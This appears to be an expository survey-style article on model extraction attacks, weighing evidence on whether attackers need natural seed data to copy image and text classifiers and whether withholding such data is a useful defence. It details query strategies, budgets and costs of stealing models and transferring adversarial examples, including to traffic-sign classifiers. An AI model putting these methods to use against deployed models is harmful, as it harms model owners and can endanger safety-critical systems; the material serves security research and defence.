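# How an attacker's access to natural data affects model extraction and the defences against it

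## How model extraction works and where seed data come in

In model extraction, an attacker copies someone else's machine-learning model by sending it inputs, recording the outputs, and training a second model on the resulting pairs. Many researchers call this model stealing, but it differs from stealing the model's file, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, excludes from the definition of model extraction. The model under attack is called the victim model, and the copy is called the substitute model, also known as a surrogate, clone or knockoff.

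An attacker needs inputs to send to the model. Seed data are the real, collected inputs that the attacker holds at the start of an attack. For a model that recognises traffic signs, the obvious choice is photographs of traffic signs, but an attacker may have few or none of these and may send other photographs, altered ones, or images from a generator. The model's owner can make copying harder by keeping real examples of the kind the model handles out of circulation if a good copy requires them, but this gives little protection if almost any picture will do.

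### Prediction services and the reasons for copying them

A prediction service lets customers use a model without possessing it. The customer sends an input over the internet, receives an answer and usually pays for each query. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell such services, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls by their trade name, machine-learning-as-a-service. The owner keeps the model's architecture and parameters hidden. Some owners instead install the model on a phone or a camera and rely on the hardware to hide it, but the model still returns answers, which are all an attacker needs to extract it.

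Suppose a company offers a traffic-sign classifier in this way. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built such a victim model from GTSRB, a public German benchmark of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They trained it on 36,629 photographs and set aside 2,580 as a pool for supplying the attacker. They then tested it on another 12,630, and it classified about 95% of them correctly.

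*I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of the field (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), distinguishes two reasons for copying a model. The first is to avoid fees and daily limits, or even to run the copy as a cheaper rival service. The second is to study the copy in order to attack the original. Attackers can search a substitute on their own machine for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong answer, and then try these on the victim. For a classifier in a car, that is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

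*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) divides the cost of a model into collecting data, labelling them and training. The paper counts commercially motivated extraction as a success only if it costs less than building the model honestly. An attacker who must first gather a large set of traffic-sign photographs has already paid for part of what the victim paid for.

### The extraction loop

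Juuti and colleagues describe a general procedure that covers most attacks. The attacker collects an initial set of unlabelled inputs and sends them to the victim model, whose outputs serve as labels. The attacker then chooses an architecture for the substitute model and trains it on these pairs. In each further round, the attacker creates new inputs, has the victim label them, adds them to the collection and trains the substitute again. The process ends when the attacker has used up the query budget, which is the maximum number of inputs they can send.

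A synthetic query is an input made by altering a seed or produced by a generator. Synthetic queries soon outnumber the seeds. If each round adds one altered version of every input already in the collection, the collection doubles each time, and *n* seeds become *n* × 2^*r* queries after *r* rounds. In an early attack by Papernot and colleagues, which Juuti and colleagues reran on images of handwritten digits, 100 seeds grew to 102,400 queries in ten rounds. Only about 0.1% of those queries were natural, but every synthetic query was derived from one of the 100 seeds, so the seeds' share of the queries is a poor measure of how much they contributed.

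Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) note in *DAWN*, a paper on marking stolen models, that some attackers send all their data and train once, while others craft new inputs as they go. A more adaptive attacker picks the queries on which the current substitute is least certain. Shafran and colleagues describe attacks in terms of three components: the attacker's data from the victim's own distribution, the attacker's other data, and the policy for choosing what to send. Attacks on language models fit the same scheme. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six, some of which select prompts from a shared pool while the rest generate their own.

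Fees, daily caps and the risk that the owner will notice limit how many queries an attacker can make. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) compares published attacks on classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. The attacks' budgets range from 1,000 queries to 30 million, or 600 for every image in the victim's training set. An attack at the upper end makes sense against a model on the attacker's own device or a very cheap service. If the service charges a noticeable price per query, the attack may cost more than labelling the data legitimately.

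### What data an attacker may hold

The possibilities run from the victim's own training images down to nothing at all.

| Attacker's data | In the traffic-sign case | Name in the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's training set | The 36,629 photographs behind the victim | Original data |
| Other in-distribution data | Photographs of different signs from the same benchmark | No separate name |
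| Related data | Sign photographs that the attacker takes on other roads with another camera | Problem-domain data |
| Unrelated data | Photographs of birds, furniture or faces | Non-problem-domain data |
| No natural data | Random noise, or images from a generator | Artificial data |

In-distribution data are natural inputs from the same source as the victim's training data, including the training set itself. An attacker who has the training images is in the strongest position, but this is often unrealistic. Fresh images from the same source put the attacker in nearly as strong a position, and experimenters usually have to get them by splitting a benchmark. The traffic-sign dataset GTSRB contains up to 30 successive photographs of the same physical sign, so Juuti and colleagues kept all photographs of a given sign in the same set. Otherwise, the attacker's supposedly different images would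 have included near-duplicates of the victim's.

The boundary between related and unrelated data is less clear. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues use a definition from transfer learning research, in which a domain consists of a space of possible inputs and a probability distribution over it. Related data have the same input space as the victim's data and a similar distribution. Unrelated data are of the same general type, such as pictures for a picture model, but have a rather different distribution. Oliynyk and colleagues treat unrelated data as the weakest knowledge an attacker can have, since anyone can download them. They don't rank artificial data, because their usefulness depends on how the attacker makes them. An attack that starts without any natural inputs is called data-free extraction.

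*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* lists several sources of seed data, including public examples, the attacker's own legitimate queries and compromised logs. A paying customer who uses the traffic-sign service for a month collects, through ordinary use, the kind of photographs the owner might hope attackers lack. Even so, Szyller and colleagues regard the lack of natural data from the victim's distribution as the attacker's main limitation.

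### Probabilities and labels

Extraction also depends on what the victim returns for each query. Given a stop sign, the classifier might return a probability for every class: 0.91 for stop, 0.06 for no entry, and 0.03 spread over the other 41 signs. Under labels-only access, it returns only "stop". A substitute can learn from the extra information in the full list about which signs the victim treats as similar.

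How much a substitute gains from learning from the victim's probabilities instead of only its labels seems to depend on the inputs. With natural seeds from the victim's own distribution, Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities raised the match between substitute and victim by three percentage points at most. The comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues includes an attack by Atli and colleagues that used 100,000 unrelated images against a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.6% accuracy. The substitute reached 88.2% accuracy when it learned from probabilities, but only 53.6% when it learned from labels. The two experiments used different tasks and methods, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but it is plausible that the extra information in probabilities makes up for less suitable inputs.

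### Accuracy and agreement

Researchers judge a substitute in two ways. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Write V(x) for the victim's answer to input x, S(x) for the substitute's and y for the true class. On n test inputs,

accuracy = (number of inputs with S(x) = y) / n

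agreement = (number of inputs with S(x) = V(x)) / n

Take ten test photographs and two imaginary substitutes, A and B.

| Photograph | True sign | Victim | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Six various signs | All correct | All correct | All correct |
| 7 | Stop | Stop | Stop | No entry |
| 8 | Yield | Yield | Priority road | Priority road |
| 9 | Speed limit 30 | Speed limit 80 | Speed limit 80 | Speed limit 30 |
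| 10 | No entry | Stop | Stop | No entry |

The victim is right on eight of the ten photographs. Substitute A is right on seven, so its accuracy is 70%. It also repeats both of the victim's mistakes, so it matches the victim on nine photographs, an agreement of 90%. Substitute B is right on eight, but its two mistakes are on photographs the victim gets right, so its accuracy is 80% and its agreement is 60%. A is therefore the better copy of the victim, even though B classifies traffic signs more accurately.

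The gap between the victim's and the substitute's accuracies is at most one minus their agreement, because one can be right and the other wrong only where their answers differ. For A, this limit is 10 points, and the gap is exactly 10. However, two models with equal accuracy can still disagree on many inputs, as B shows.

The right measure depends on the attacker's motive. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) matches accuracy to theft, where the attacker wants a working product, and agreement to reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to know how the victim model behaves, including its mistakes. Published agreement figures can be calculated differently from the simple share defined above. Juuti and colleagues report a macro-averaged F-score, which treats the victim model's answers as the truth, scores each class separately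 and averages the scores, so rare signs count as much as common ones.

### Why the choice of inputs matters

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each answer. A query reveals the victim's answer at a single point. The substitute's predictions for other inputs are likely to be good near the points the attacker has queried, but may be worthless far from them.

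Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a victim model that separates two classes along the boundary y = αx, and users who care only about inputs with x between 20 and 80. If the same straight line runs through the whole space, any two data points on it determine α, so an attacker could copy the useful part of the model without sending an input from that range. Suppose instead that the boundary breaks into separate segments outside the range, each with its own slope and intercept. Users notice no change, but an attacker who does not know where the useful range begins must learn the whole boundary. In the most broken-up version, the boundary has nine unknown numbers and takes at least ten data points to learn. The example is contrived, and it does not show whether real networks are more like the single line or the broken one.

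Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tested how the choice of query images affects extraction from a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy. When they sent images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, the substitute reached 93.5%. It reached at most 66.6% with SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and at most 37.2% with the handwritten digits of MNIST. When they mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from SVHN or MNIST, accuracy fell as the share of SVHN or MNIST images grew.

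CIFAR-100 does not fit neatly into the categories above. Its images belong to a different classification task, which would make them unrelated data, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, and Truong and colleagues attribute most of the success to this shared origin. "Unrelated" data can therefore range from images similar to the target model's training data to digits on a blank background, and a result with one unrelated dataset may not hold for another.

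The difficulty of the task matters too. When Truong and colleagues attacked a victim that reads house numbers, completely random inputs were enough to train a substitute with over 84% accuracy. They suspect that digits are easier to learn. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Juuti and colleagues saw the reverse on handwritten digits. They tested an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that starts from random points in the input space. Its substitute matched the victim on random inputs better than those of rival attacks did, but after 102,400 queries it agreed with the victim on only 6.3% of actual digits. The two experiments used different methods, and neither shows what random queries achieve in general. Mismatched inputs can still be useful. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey with experiments of its own, reports that substitutes recovered meaningful behaviour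 despite a large mismatch in data.

### How the literature divides

In a 2025 paper, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 44 studies of attacks on image classifiers by the data they give the attacker. They report that 49% of the studies use unrelated data, 33% the victim's original data, 27% artificial data and 18% related data. The shares add up to more than 100% because some studies test several kinds. Counting the individual entries in their list gives slightly different figures, with 19 studies (43%) using unrelated data, 15 (34%) original data, 14 (32%) artificial data and 8 (18%) related data.

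These figures reflect what researchers assume attackers have, not what attackers actually have. The original-data category includes attackers who hold less than 5% of the training set, so it mixes very strong attackers with rather weak ones. Related data come last, and only one of the 44 studies relies on them alone, although Oliynyk and colleagues consider it highly plausible that an attacker could obtain them, since so many images are freely available. The studies also measure success differently, with 26 reporting only accuracy, 6 only agreement and 12 both. Shafran and colleagues add that attacks tend to differ in both data and query policy, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result comes from a better attack method or from more informative images.

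Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this evidence. Juuti and colleagues hold that an attacker needs natural seed data to copy a model well, so such data are worth withholding. Shafran and colleagues agree that success depends on data from the victim's distribution, but infer that the threat is often exaggerated, because an attacker who has such data bears costs comparable to the victim's. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) hold that usable images are too common to withhold, because random pictures from another distribution gave them a well-performing copy. They estimate that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service can cost as little as $30. Truong and colleagues accept that ordinary attacks need images similar to the victim's, and propose training a generator to produce the queries instead of collecting images.

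## The case that natural seed data are necessary and worth withholding

The argument for withholding seed data begins with the size of the input space. An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST benchmark has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236, and hardly any of them would look like a digit. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that the victim's answers to every possible input would amount to a copy of the model, but no attacker could send so many queries. The attacker must therefore choose a tiny part of the space to query. Only the part that contains digits is useful to a customer, and a few real digits show the attacker where it is.

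Juuti and colleagues turned this intuition into a claim about neural networks. They conclude that natural seed samples "are necessary to extract a substitute model" that agrees closely with the victim on real test images. They think synthetic queries also help a great deal, but less per query than natural ones. In a 2019 talk, they said more bluntly that natural data are better, so "use as much as possible". At the end of the paper, they advise owners that limiting an attacker's access to natural seeds, where possible, can limit extraction. This advice takes up one sentence in a paper that mainly proposes a detector for suspicious queries, but more evidence supports it than its length suggests.

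### The effect of the number of seeds

Juuti and colleagues first measured how well an attacker could extract a model using only natural seeds, with no synthetic queries. They tested this on MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs. For the digits, they trained ten victim models, each on about 54,000 images, and kept the remaining 6,000 or so as a pool for the attacker. The victims classified 98% of test digits correctly on average. Victims and substitutes both started from random weights, so a substitute could learn only from the attacker's images and the victim's answers.

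With 5 seeds per class, the attacker holds 50 digits or 215 traffic signs. Raising this to 50 per class (500 digits or 2,150 signs) increased the substitute's agreement with the victim by 23 percentage points on MNIST, to 93%, and by 29 points on GTSRB, to 47%. Agreement must therefore have started at about 70% and 18%. The digit result is striking because 500 images are less than 1% of the number the victim trained on.

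The traffic-sign result is much weaker, and Juuti and colleagues suspect that the attacker's photographs differed too much from the victim's. The make-up of the pool probably mattered too. If each series in it had the full 30 shots of one sign, its 2,580 photographs would show only 86 different signs, or two per class, and an attacker's 50 stop-sign seeds would be repeated shots of only two signs. An attacker with 50 different stop signs would presumably do better, so the experiment may well understate how much varied natural data help an attacker on this task.

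Attackers can also use seeds to choose their training settings, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each correction) and the number of passes through the data. Papernot and colleagues fixed these by rule of thumb. Juuti and colleagues tried many combinations on the labelled seeds, training on four fifths of them and checking on the remaining fifth, and kept the best. With ten seeds per class in both cases and no synthetic queries, this raised agreement from 40.0% to 82.9% on digits and from 4.8% to 32.0% on signs. How much a leaked seed helps the attacker therefore depends heavily on how well the attacker trains, and anyone who judged the danger from the older training method would have greatly underestimated it.

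### Two earlier attacks

Juuti and colleagues reran two published attacks, one starting from random points and the other from a few real images, to find out what happens without natural seeds.

The seedless attack comes from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Its logic is easiest to see with logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each of *d* input values by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the sum into a probability:

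f(x) = σ(w · x + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

An attacker who receives the probability can invert σ to get a linear equation in the *d* weights and β. There are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 independent random queries are enough to recover the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues copied a set of such models exactly with 41 queries on average. The queries did not have to resemble real data, because the same weights apply everywhere in the input space.

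Neural networks have no such simple solution, but a similar approach worked on a small one. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 2,225 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that they had trained on census records. They sent it 11,125 random points, or five per parameter, and trained a substitute on the probabilities it returned. The substitute agreed with the victim on 99.96% of real test records. Copying small networks from labels alone took far more queries. With 100 queries per parameter, or 108,200 on average, agreement on test data was 99.16%. Extraction without seed data therefore already worked in 2016, though only on models much smaller than an image classifier. Juuti and colleagues tested a version that uses random points for a quarter of its queries and a line search for the rest, which looks for points near the boundaries between the substitute's classes.

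Papernot and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted a substitute good enough to produce adversarial examples, and they assumed labels-only access. They had tried querying with Gaussian noise, but the resulting substitutes failed to learn, probably, they thought, because noise does not represent the inputs the victim was built for. So they began with a small set of natural images, spread evenly over the classes, and extended it by a method they call Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. Each new image x′ comes from an existing image x:

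x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_c(x) / ∂x)

Here F is the current substitute, c is the class the victim gave to x, and F_c(x) is the substitute's output for that class. The derivative, one row of a table called the Jacobian, shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower that output. Only the sign counts, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by the same amount λ. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with λ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.4 becomes 0.5 or 0.3. The new images then go through the usual loop of labelling and retraining. The aim is to query in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, because a mistake about the victim's boundary is most likely there.

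Juuti and colleagues show with a toy example that this procedure can move an image towards the nearest other class and then back again, so that later queries add little. They therefore tried a variant that moves each image towards a randomly chosen class. Another variant does not use the substitute and instead shifts the colour channels of an image at random.

### Results at about 100,000 queries

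In the comparison, the seeded attacks had ten natural images per class, and all attacks had roughly the same query budget. The figures measure the extracted models' agreement with the victim on real test images.

| Attack | Natural seeds | Digits, seeds only | Digits, 102,400 queries | Signs, seeds only | Signs, 110,880 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | None | – | 6.3% | – | 0.2% |
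| Papernot and colleagues | 10 per class | 40.0% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Juuti and colleagues, random class | 10 per class | 82.9% | 97.9% | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| Juuti and colleagues, random colour | 10 per class | – | – | 32.0% | 62.5% |

The 0.2% agreement is a class-averaged F-score, which is why it can be lower than the simple agreement rate expected from guessing among 43 signs. A substitute that gave the same answer to every photograph would score zero on the other 42 signs and average a few tenths of a percent at most. The seedless substitute had apparently learned almost nothing about traffic signs, even though it received the victim's probabilities. The attack by Papernot and colleagues needs only labels.

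On digits, 100 real images made the difference between a useless copy and a good one. On signs, seeds alone were not enough, and the method mattered nearly as much. In their 2019 talk, Juuti and colleagues gave separate figures for their two improvements to the older seeded attack. Better training settings raised agreement on signs from 16.9% to 39.6%, and replacing the gradient steps with random colour changes raised it again to 62.5%. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the colour changes helped because the photographs differ so much in contrast. On digits, where there is no colour to vary and the method could only alter brightness, it lowered agreement by about seven points.

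### The exchange rate between real and synthetic queries

The two experiments together give an estimate of how many synthetic queries match one real image. On MNIST, both begin with 100 seeds and agreement of about 83%. Adding 400 more real digits raised agreement to 93%, while adding 102,300 synthetic queries raised it to about 98%. The average gain was 0.025 percentage points per real digit and 0.00015 per synthetic query, so by this estimate one real digit raised agreement as much as about 170 synthetic queries.

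On traffic signs, a substitute model trained with 430 seed photographs reached 32% agreement with the target model. Adding 1,720 photographs raised agreement to 47%, almost exactly what about 110,000 synthetic queries made with gradients achieved, so each photograph was worth about 60 of those queries. When the synthetic queries were made with random colour changes instead, each photograph was worth only about 30, and the synthetic queries eventually reached much higher agreement than the added photographs did.

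These ratios are averages, and they probably overstate the advantage of real images because returns to synthetic queries diminish quickly. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with 150 seeds, their substitute's accuracy reached 80.4% after four rounds of augmentation and only 81.2% after six, although the number of queries had quadrupled. Most of the 102,300 synthetic digits may therefore have contributed little, and stopping the count earlier would make the comparison less lopsided.

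Even taken at face value, an exchange rate between seeds and queries does not make the seeds necessary. The attacker with 100 seeds and a large budget finished with a closer copy of the digit classifier than the attacker with 500 seeds and no synthetic queries. If queries cost little, the first attacker is no worse off for having fewer seeds. Tramèr and colleagues give Amazon's price at the time as $0.0001 per prediction, so 102,400 queries would cost about $10. At that price, withholding 400 digits seems unlikely to deter anyone, although a service that charged more or capped its customers' queries would be in a better position.

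### Why the seedless attack failed

Juuti and colleagues' claim that natural seed data are necessary rests mainly on the failure of the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. But the two attacks compared differed in query strategy as well as seeds. Tramèr and colleagues' attack searched for boundaries between random points, while the other took gradient steps from real images. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gap between 6.3% and 95.1% is due to the seeds rather than the query strategy. A cleaner test would have started the same augmentation method from random images.

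The query budget was also very small for a method of this kind. The digit classifier had 486,011 parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest network Tramèr and colleagues had copied. The attack made 102,400 queries, or about 0.2 per parameter, whereas the earlier attacks had succeeded with five per parameter when using probabilities and 100 when using labels. If the number of queries needed grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the attacker would need about 2.4 million queries with probabilities or 49 million with labels. In their talk, Juuti and colleagues estimate that the method would need far more than 500,000 queries to succeed.

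Those who consider seeds necessary can reply that the seeded attack copied a network of the same size with the same budget, so a shortage of queries per parameter cannot be the whole obstacle. That shortage matters only to an attacker who is trying to learn the model's behaviour on every input. An attacker who knows which inputs look like digits needs to match the victim only on those, and can ignore its behaviour on random noise. This is a strong argument that seeds save queries, perhaps millions of them, but not that an attacker without seeds must fail.

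*Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer, 2019) shows that an attacker does not need natural queries to make a close copy of a model, at least for MNIST. The attacker knew the architecture of the victim, a digit classifier with 99.03% accuracy, and received its output probabilities. The attacker sent only 600,000 images in which each pixel was black or white at random, with a different proportion of white pixels in each batch. The substitute reached 95.93% accuracy on real digits. Since the victim was wrong on less than 1% of those digits, the two models must have given the same answer on at least about 95% of them.

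The same method did worse as the task changed, even with images of the same size:

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.03% | 95.93% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.79% | 81.18% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 92.16% | 75.31% |
| Letters in many typefaces (notMNIST) | 88.62% | 10.47% |

One reason may be that the victim assigns very few noise images to some classes. The clothing classifier labelled only 12 of 600,000 noise images as sneakers, and the substitute mistook sneakers for sandals. Starting with ten natural seeds per class prevents this problem. But uneven coverage cannot explain the failure on letters, where even the rarest class received 3,950 images.

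The kind of noise made an even larger difference. In a smaller test on MNIST, with about 60,000 queries, uniform noise produced a substitute with 11.72% accuracy, little better than guessing. Noise from the Ising model, a tool from physics in which neighbouring pixels tend to take related values, produced one with 98.02%, although neither kind of noise contains digits. The attacker seems to have needed inputs with patches and edges somewhat like those of handwriting, which can come from sources other than real handwriting. However, Roberts and colleagues could tell which noise worked because they had real digits to test the substitutes on. An attacker with no natural data would have no such check and might not know whether the copy was accurate.

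Later work further weakens the claim that natural seeds are necessary. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) copied a traffic-sign classifier to 88.3% accuracy using a generator and no natural images, though they allowed the attack 30 million queries. In the same experiments, Jacobian-based augmentation from 100 real seeds did worse than plain noise on both traffic signs and house numbers. A few seeds therefore don't guarantee an advantage, at least when there are only two or three per type of sign and the attacker augments them poorly.

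Two other features of the experiments by Juuti and colleagues limit how far their conclusion applies. First, they gave the attacker the victim's architecture. This probably matters less than it seems, because when they paired victims and substitutes of five different designs on MNIST, a substitute at least as complex as the victim nearly always agreed with it about as well as one of the same design did. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore choose a larger network. Second, and more importantly, they trained every network from scratch. They note that attacks on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 had used networks already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, for both victim and substitute. An attacker who does this starts with weights learned from a great deal of natural data, so the seed counts above are weak evidence of how many seeds that attacker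 would need.

### From the experiments to the advice

Even if seeds are useful but not necessary, keeping them scarce might still be worthwhile. Advising owners to do so requires evidence that an attacker with fewer seeds ends up with a worse copy even after doing everything else possible. Juuti and colleagues did not quite test this. They varied the number of seeds only when the attacker sent no synthetic queries, and they tested synthetic queries only with ten seeds per class. Their results don't show whether an attacker with five seed images of digits per class and 100,000 synthetic queries would have done noticeably worse than one with fifty images per class and the same number of queries.

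Papernot and colleagues come closer. Attacking a traffic-sign classifier with six rounds of augmentation, they reached 71.4% accuracy from 1,000 seeds and 60.1% from 500. The gap may not be due to seed count alone, because the attacker with 1,000 seeds also sent twice as many queries and the substitutes had different architectures. Both figures are also probably too high, since, as Juuti and colleagues point out, photographs of the same physical sign could appear in both the seeds and the test images. When Juuti and colleagues reran the attack with 430 seeds and separate signs, agreement was only 16.9%, as shown in the table above. Accuracy and agreement are not strictly comparable, but part of the drop may come from removing near-duplicates. If so, an owner has particular reason to guard images very close to those the model will receive in use.

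The claim that natural seed data are necessary concerns how well the substitute agrees with the victim. An attacker who only wants to make the victim err needs much less data. Juuti and colleagues trained a substitute traffic-sign classifier with five seeds per sign, labels-only access and no synthetic queries, and 91% of the adversarial examples they made on it also fooled the victim, counting any wrong answer as a success. For digits, the figure was 20% with five seeds per class and 48% with fifty. Limiting the attacker's seeds would have given the digit classifier some protection but the sign classifier almost none, and a sign classifier's mistakes could cause a crash. The alterations were large, up to a quarter of the full brightness range, so subtler ones would probably have succeeded less often.

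In the later talk *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan (2025), one of the paper's authors, judges current methods of preventing or detecting extraction ineffective and recommends deterrence instead, through techniques that let owners prove a suspect model derives from theirs. Withholding seed data is not among the defences in the talk. This suggests that Asokan does not see withholding as a general answer, though it is hardly a retraction, since the original advice applied only where restriction is possible.

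How often a defender can restrict access to seeds depends on how easily an attacker can make them. Juuti and colleagues assume that the attacker has a few natural examples of every class, reasoning that a service's classes must mean something to its customers. Anyone who knows that a model classifies handwritten digits can write some. Papernot and colleagues did this, drawing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and using them to train a substitute for a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. After six rounds, the substitute had 67.0% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for one that started from 150 MNIST images. The hand-drawn seeds were clearly worse, though there were also fewer of them. But the accuracy of the substitute trained from them had risen by ten points in the last round and showed no sign of levelling off. Of the adversarial examples made with this substitute, 78.7% fooled the MetaMind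 classifier, compared with 84.2% for the other substitute.

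## The case that the attacker's data decide the outcome and the threat is overstated

An attacker who draws a hundred digits on a trackpad knows which digit each drawing shows, and could train a classifier on the labelled drawings without querying the victim. A fair test of an extraction attack would therefore measure how much better the substitute is than a model the attacker could have built without the victim.

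Shafran and colleagues raised this question about the whole field in a paper first posted in October 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Researchers had commonly presumed that model extraction saves an attacker the cost of both collecting and labelling data. Shafran and colleagues find that attackers often save only the labelling cost, because the usual attacks rely on examples from the victim's own distribution. They argue that having such data matters more than any method of choosing queries, and that an attacker who has them gets little from the victim except labels.

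### The victim as a source of labels

Suppose a developer and an attacker have the same 25,000 unlabelled photographs. The developer pays people to label them, while the attacker sends them to the victim model and uses its outputs as labels. Both then train the same network. If the two networks perform equally well, the victim has served only as a "labelling oracle", doing the work of a hired annotator.

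Shafran and colleagues ran this comparison and found that the victim's labels did no better than the true ones. This may be surprising, because engineers often train a small network on a large one's probabilities to pass on more than the correct answers, a technique called knowledge distillation. They also report conditions in which probabilities help, so the result is strongest when the attacker receives only labels.

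This result was almost inevitable when the victim returns only labels. Networks usually classify their own training images almost perfectly, so if the attacker's images come from the victim's training set, the victim's labels nearly all match the true ones. On fresh images, a victim with 95.54% accuracy gets about one label in 22 wrong, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to learn better from such labels than from correct ones. An attacker who wants accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the victim's labels unless they are cheaper.

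Later measurements in *Attackers Can Do Better* are consistent with this view. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 45,000 images from the original dataset. They saw only the victims' predicted labels and used substitutes with the same architecture as the victims. The substitutes reproduced between 95% and 98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. The substitute that repeated only 21% of the mistakes reached 96.67% accuracy, against its victim's 93.61%. It had an advantage because it started from weights trained on ImageNet and the victim did not. Even so, it seems to have learned the task more than it learned the victim's particular behaviour.

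A similar idea appears earlier in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, which says that extraction by training is hard without natural data and assumes that the attacker can collect public unlabelled inputs. It considers this assumption reasonable for a thief, since someone who steals a model for their own use must have inputs they want labelled.

### Querying without knowing where the task lies

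Shafran and colleagues' example of a linear classifier that customers use only for x between 20 and 80 shows why in-distribution data can be so valuable, even without labels. If the classifier is a single line, y = αx, the only unknown is α. Adding one segment on each side of the useful range, each with its own slope and intercept, gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 unknowns. Adding two segments on each side gives 1 + 4 × 2 = 9.

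An attacker who determines each segment from two points on it needs 2, 6 and 10 points for the three versions, but an attacker who knows the useful range needs only two points for each version.

When the victim returns only a label, finding a point on the boundary takes several queries. The attacker can hold x fixed, try the midpoint of y's range, see which side of the boundary it falls on, and repeat in the half that contains the boundary. Ten such queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the range. The informed attacker then needs about 20 queries, and the uninformed attacker needs about 100 in the most broken-up version, assuming it is clear which segment each point belongs to. Each extra pair of segments adds four unknowns for the uninformed attacker and none for the informed one.

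If inputs had only one dimension, a few genuine ones would reveal the useful range. Photographs vary in many more ways, so a dozen pictures of stop signs show roughly what kind of input the victim model is built for, but not the full variety of lighting, angles and backgrounds it handles. This may be why the advantage of in-distribution data keeps growing well beyond the first few examples.

### Accuracy and the amount of in-distribution data

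Shafran and colleagues measured that advantage on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a benchmark with about 393,000 training pairs of English sentences. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 95.54% | 83.64% |
| Substitute with 50% of the training data | 92.09% | 81.94% |
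| Substitute with 10% of the training data | 79.21% | 77.85% |

With half the data, the substitutes came within 3.5 points of the image victim and 1.7 points of the text victim. With a tenth, they were 16.3 and 5.8 points behind. The smaller gaps for text are not directly comparable with those for images, because a tenth of MNLI is about 39,000 sentence pairs and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. Guessing also scores higher on MNLI (about 33%) than on CIFAR-10 (about 10%). Models that reach 84% on MNLI have normally been pretrained on a lot of other text, and a substitute can start with the same advantage.

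Queries from outside the victim's distribution helped a great deal when the attacker had 1% of the training data (500 images or about 3,900 sentence pairs), but hardly at all when the attacker had 50%. The claim that data matter more than strategy therefore fits attackers with many thousands of real examples better than those with a handful. The attackers in Juuti and colleagues' experiments had ten seeds per class, which put them in the range where additional queries help most.

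Anyone who could obtain half of a victim's training set, or 25,000 suitable images, could probably obtain labels for them too and, by the comparison above, train an equally good model without extracting the victim's. This is the main reason Shafran and colleagues think that published success rates exaggerate the threat. When an experimenter gives the attacker a large part of the benchmark, high accuracy is weak evidence that the attack works well unless one also knows what accuracy the same data would have achieved with true labels.

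### False answers outside the task

Any help that other queries give an attacker with few real examples depends on how the victim behaves on inputs outside its task. Shafran and colleagues tested this on real networks, using a counterpart of the broken line. They altered the victim so that it answered inputs from its own task normally but gave false answers to others. Every answer was still an ordinary-looking class, so the attacker could not tell from the answers which were genuine.

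Attackers with little in-distribution data did worse, because they relied on the queries that now trained their substitute models to behave incorrectly. An attacker with half the training data had gained almost nothing from those queries and could leave them out.

The alteration reduced the victim's accuracy on its real task, and Shafran and colleagues say they do not propose it as a defence. The experiment does show that the information an attacker gets from unsuitable inputs is a by-product of how networks are usually trained, and that an owner could in principle remove it. But most victims have not been altered, and an attacker can still exploit them. The test also assumes that the victim can recognise inputs from outside its task, which is harder when an attacker sends realistic ones. *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes its own defence, criticises most earlier defences for assuming that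 attackers' queries come from outside the distribution.

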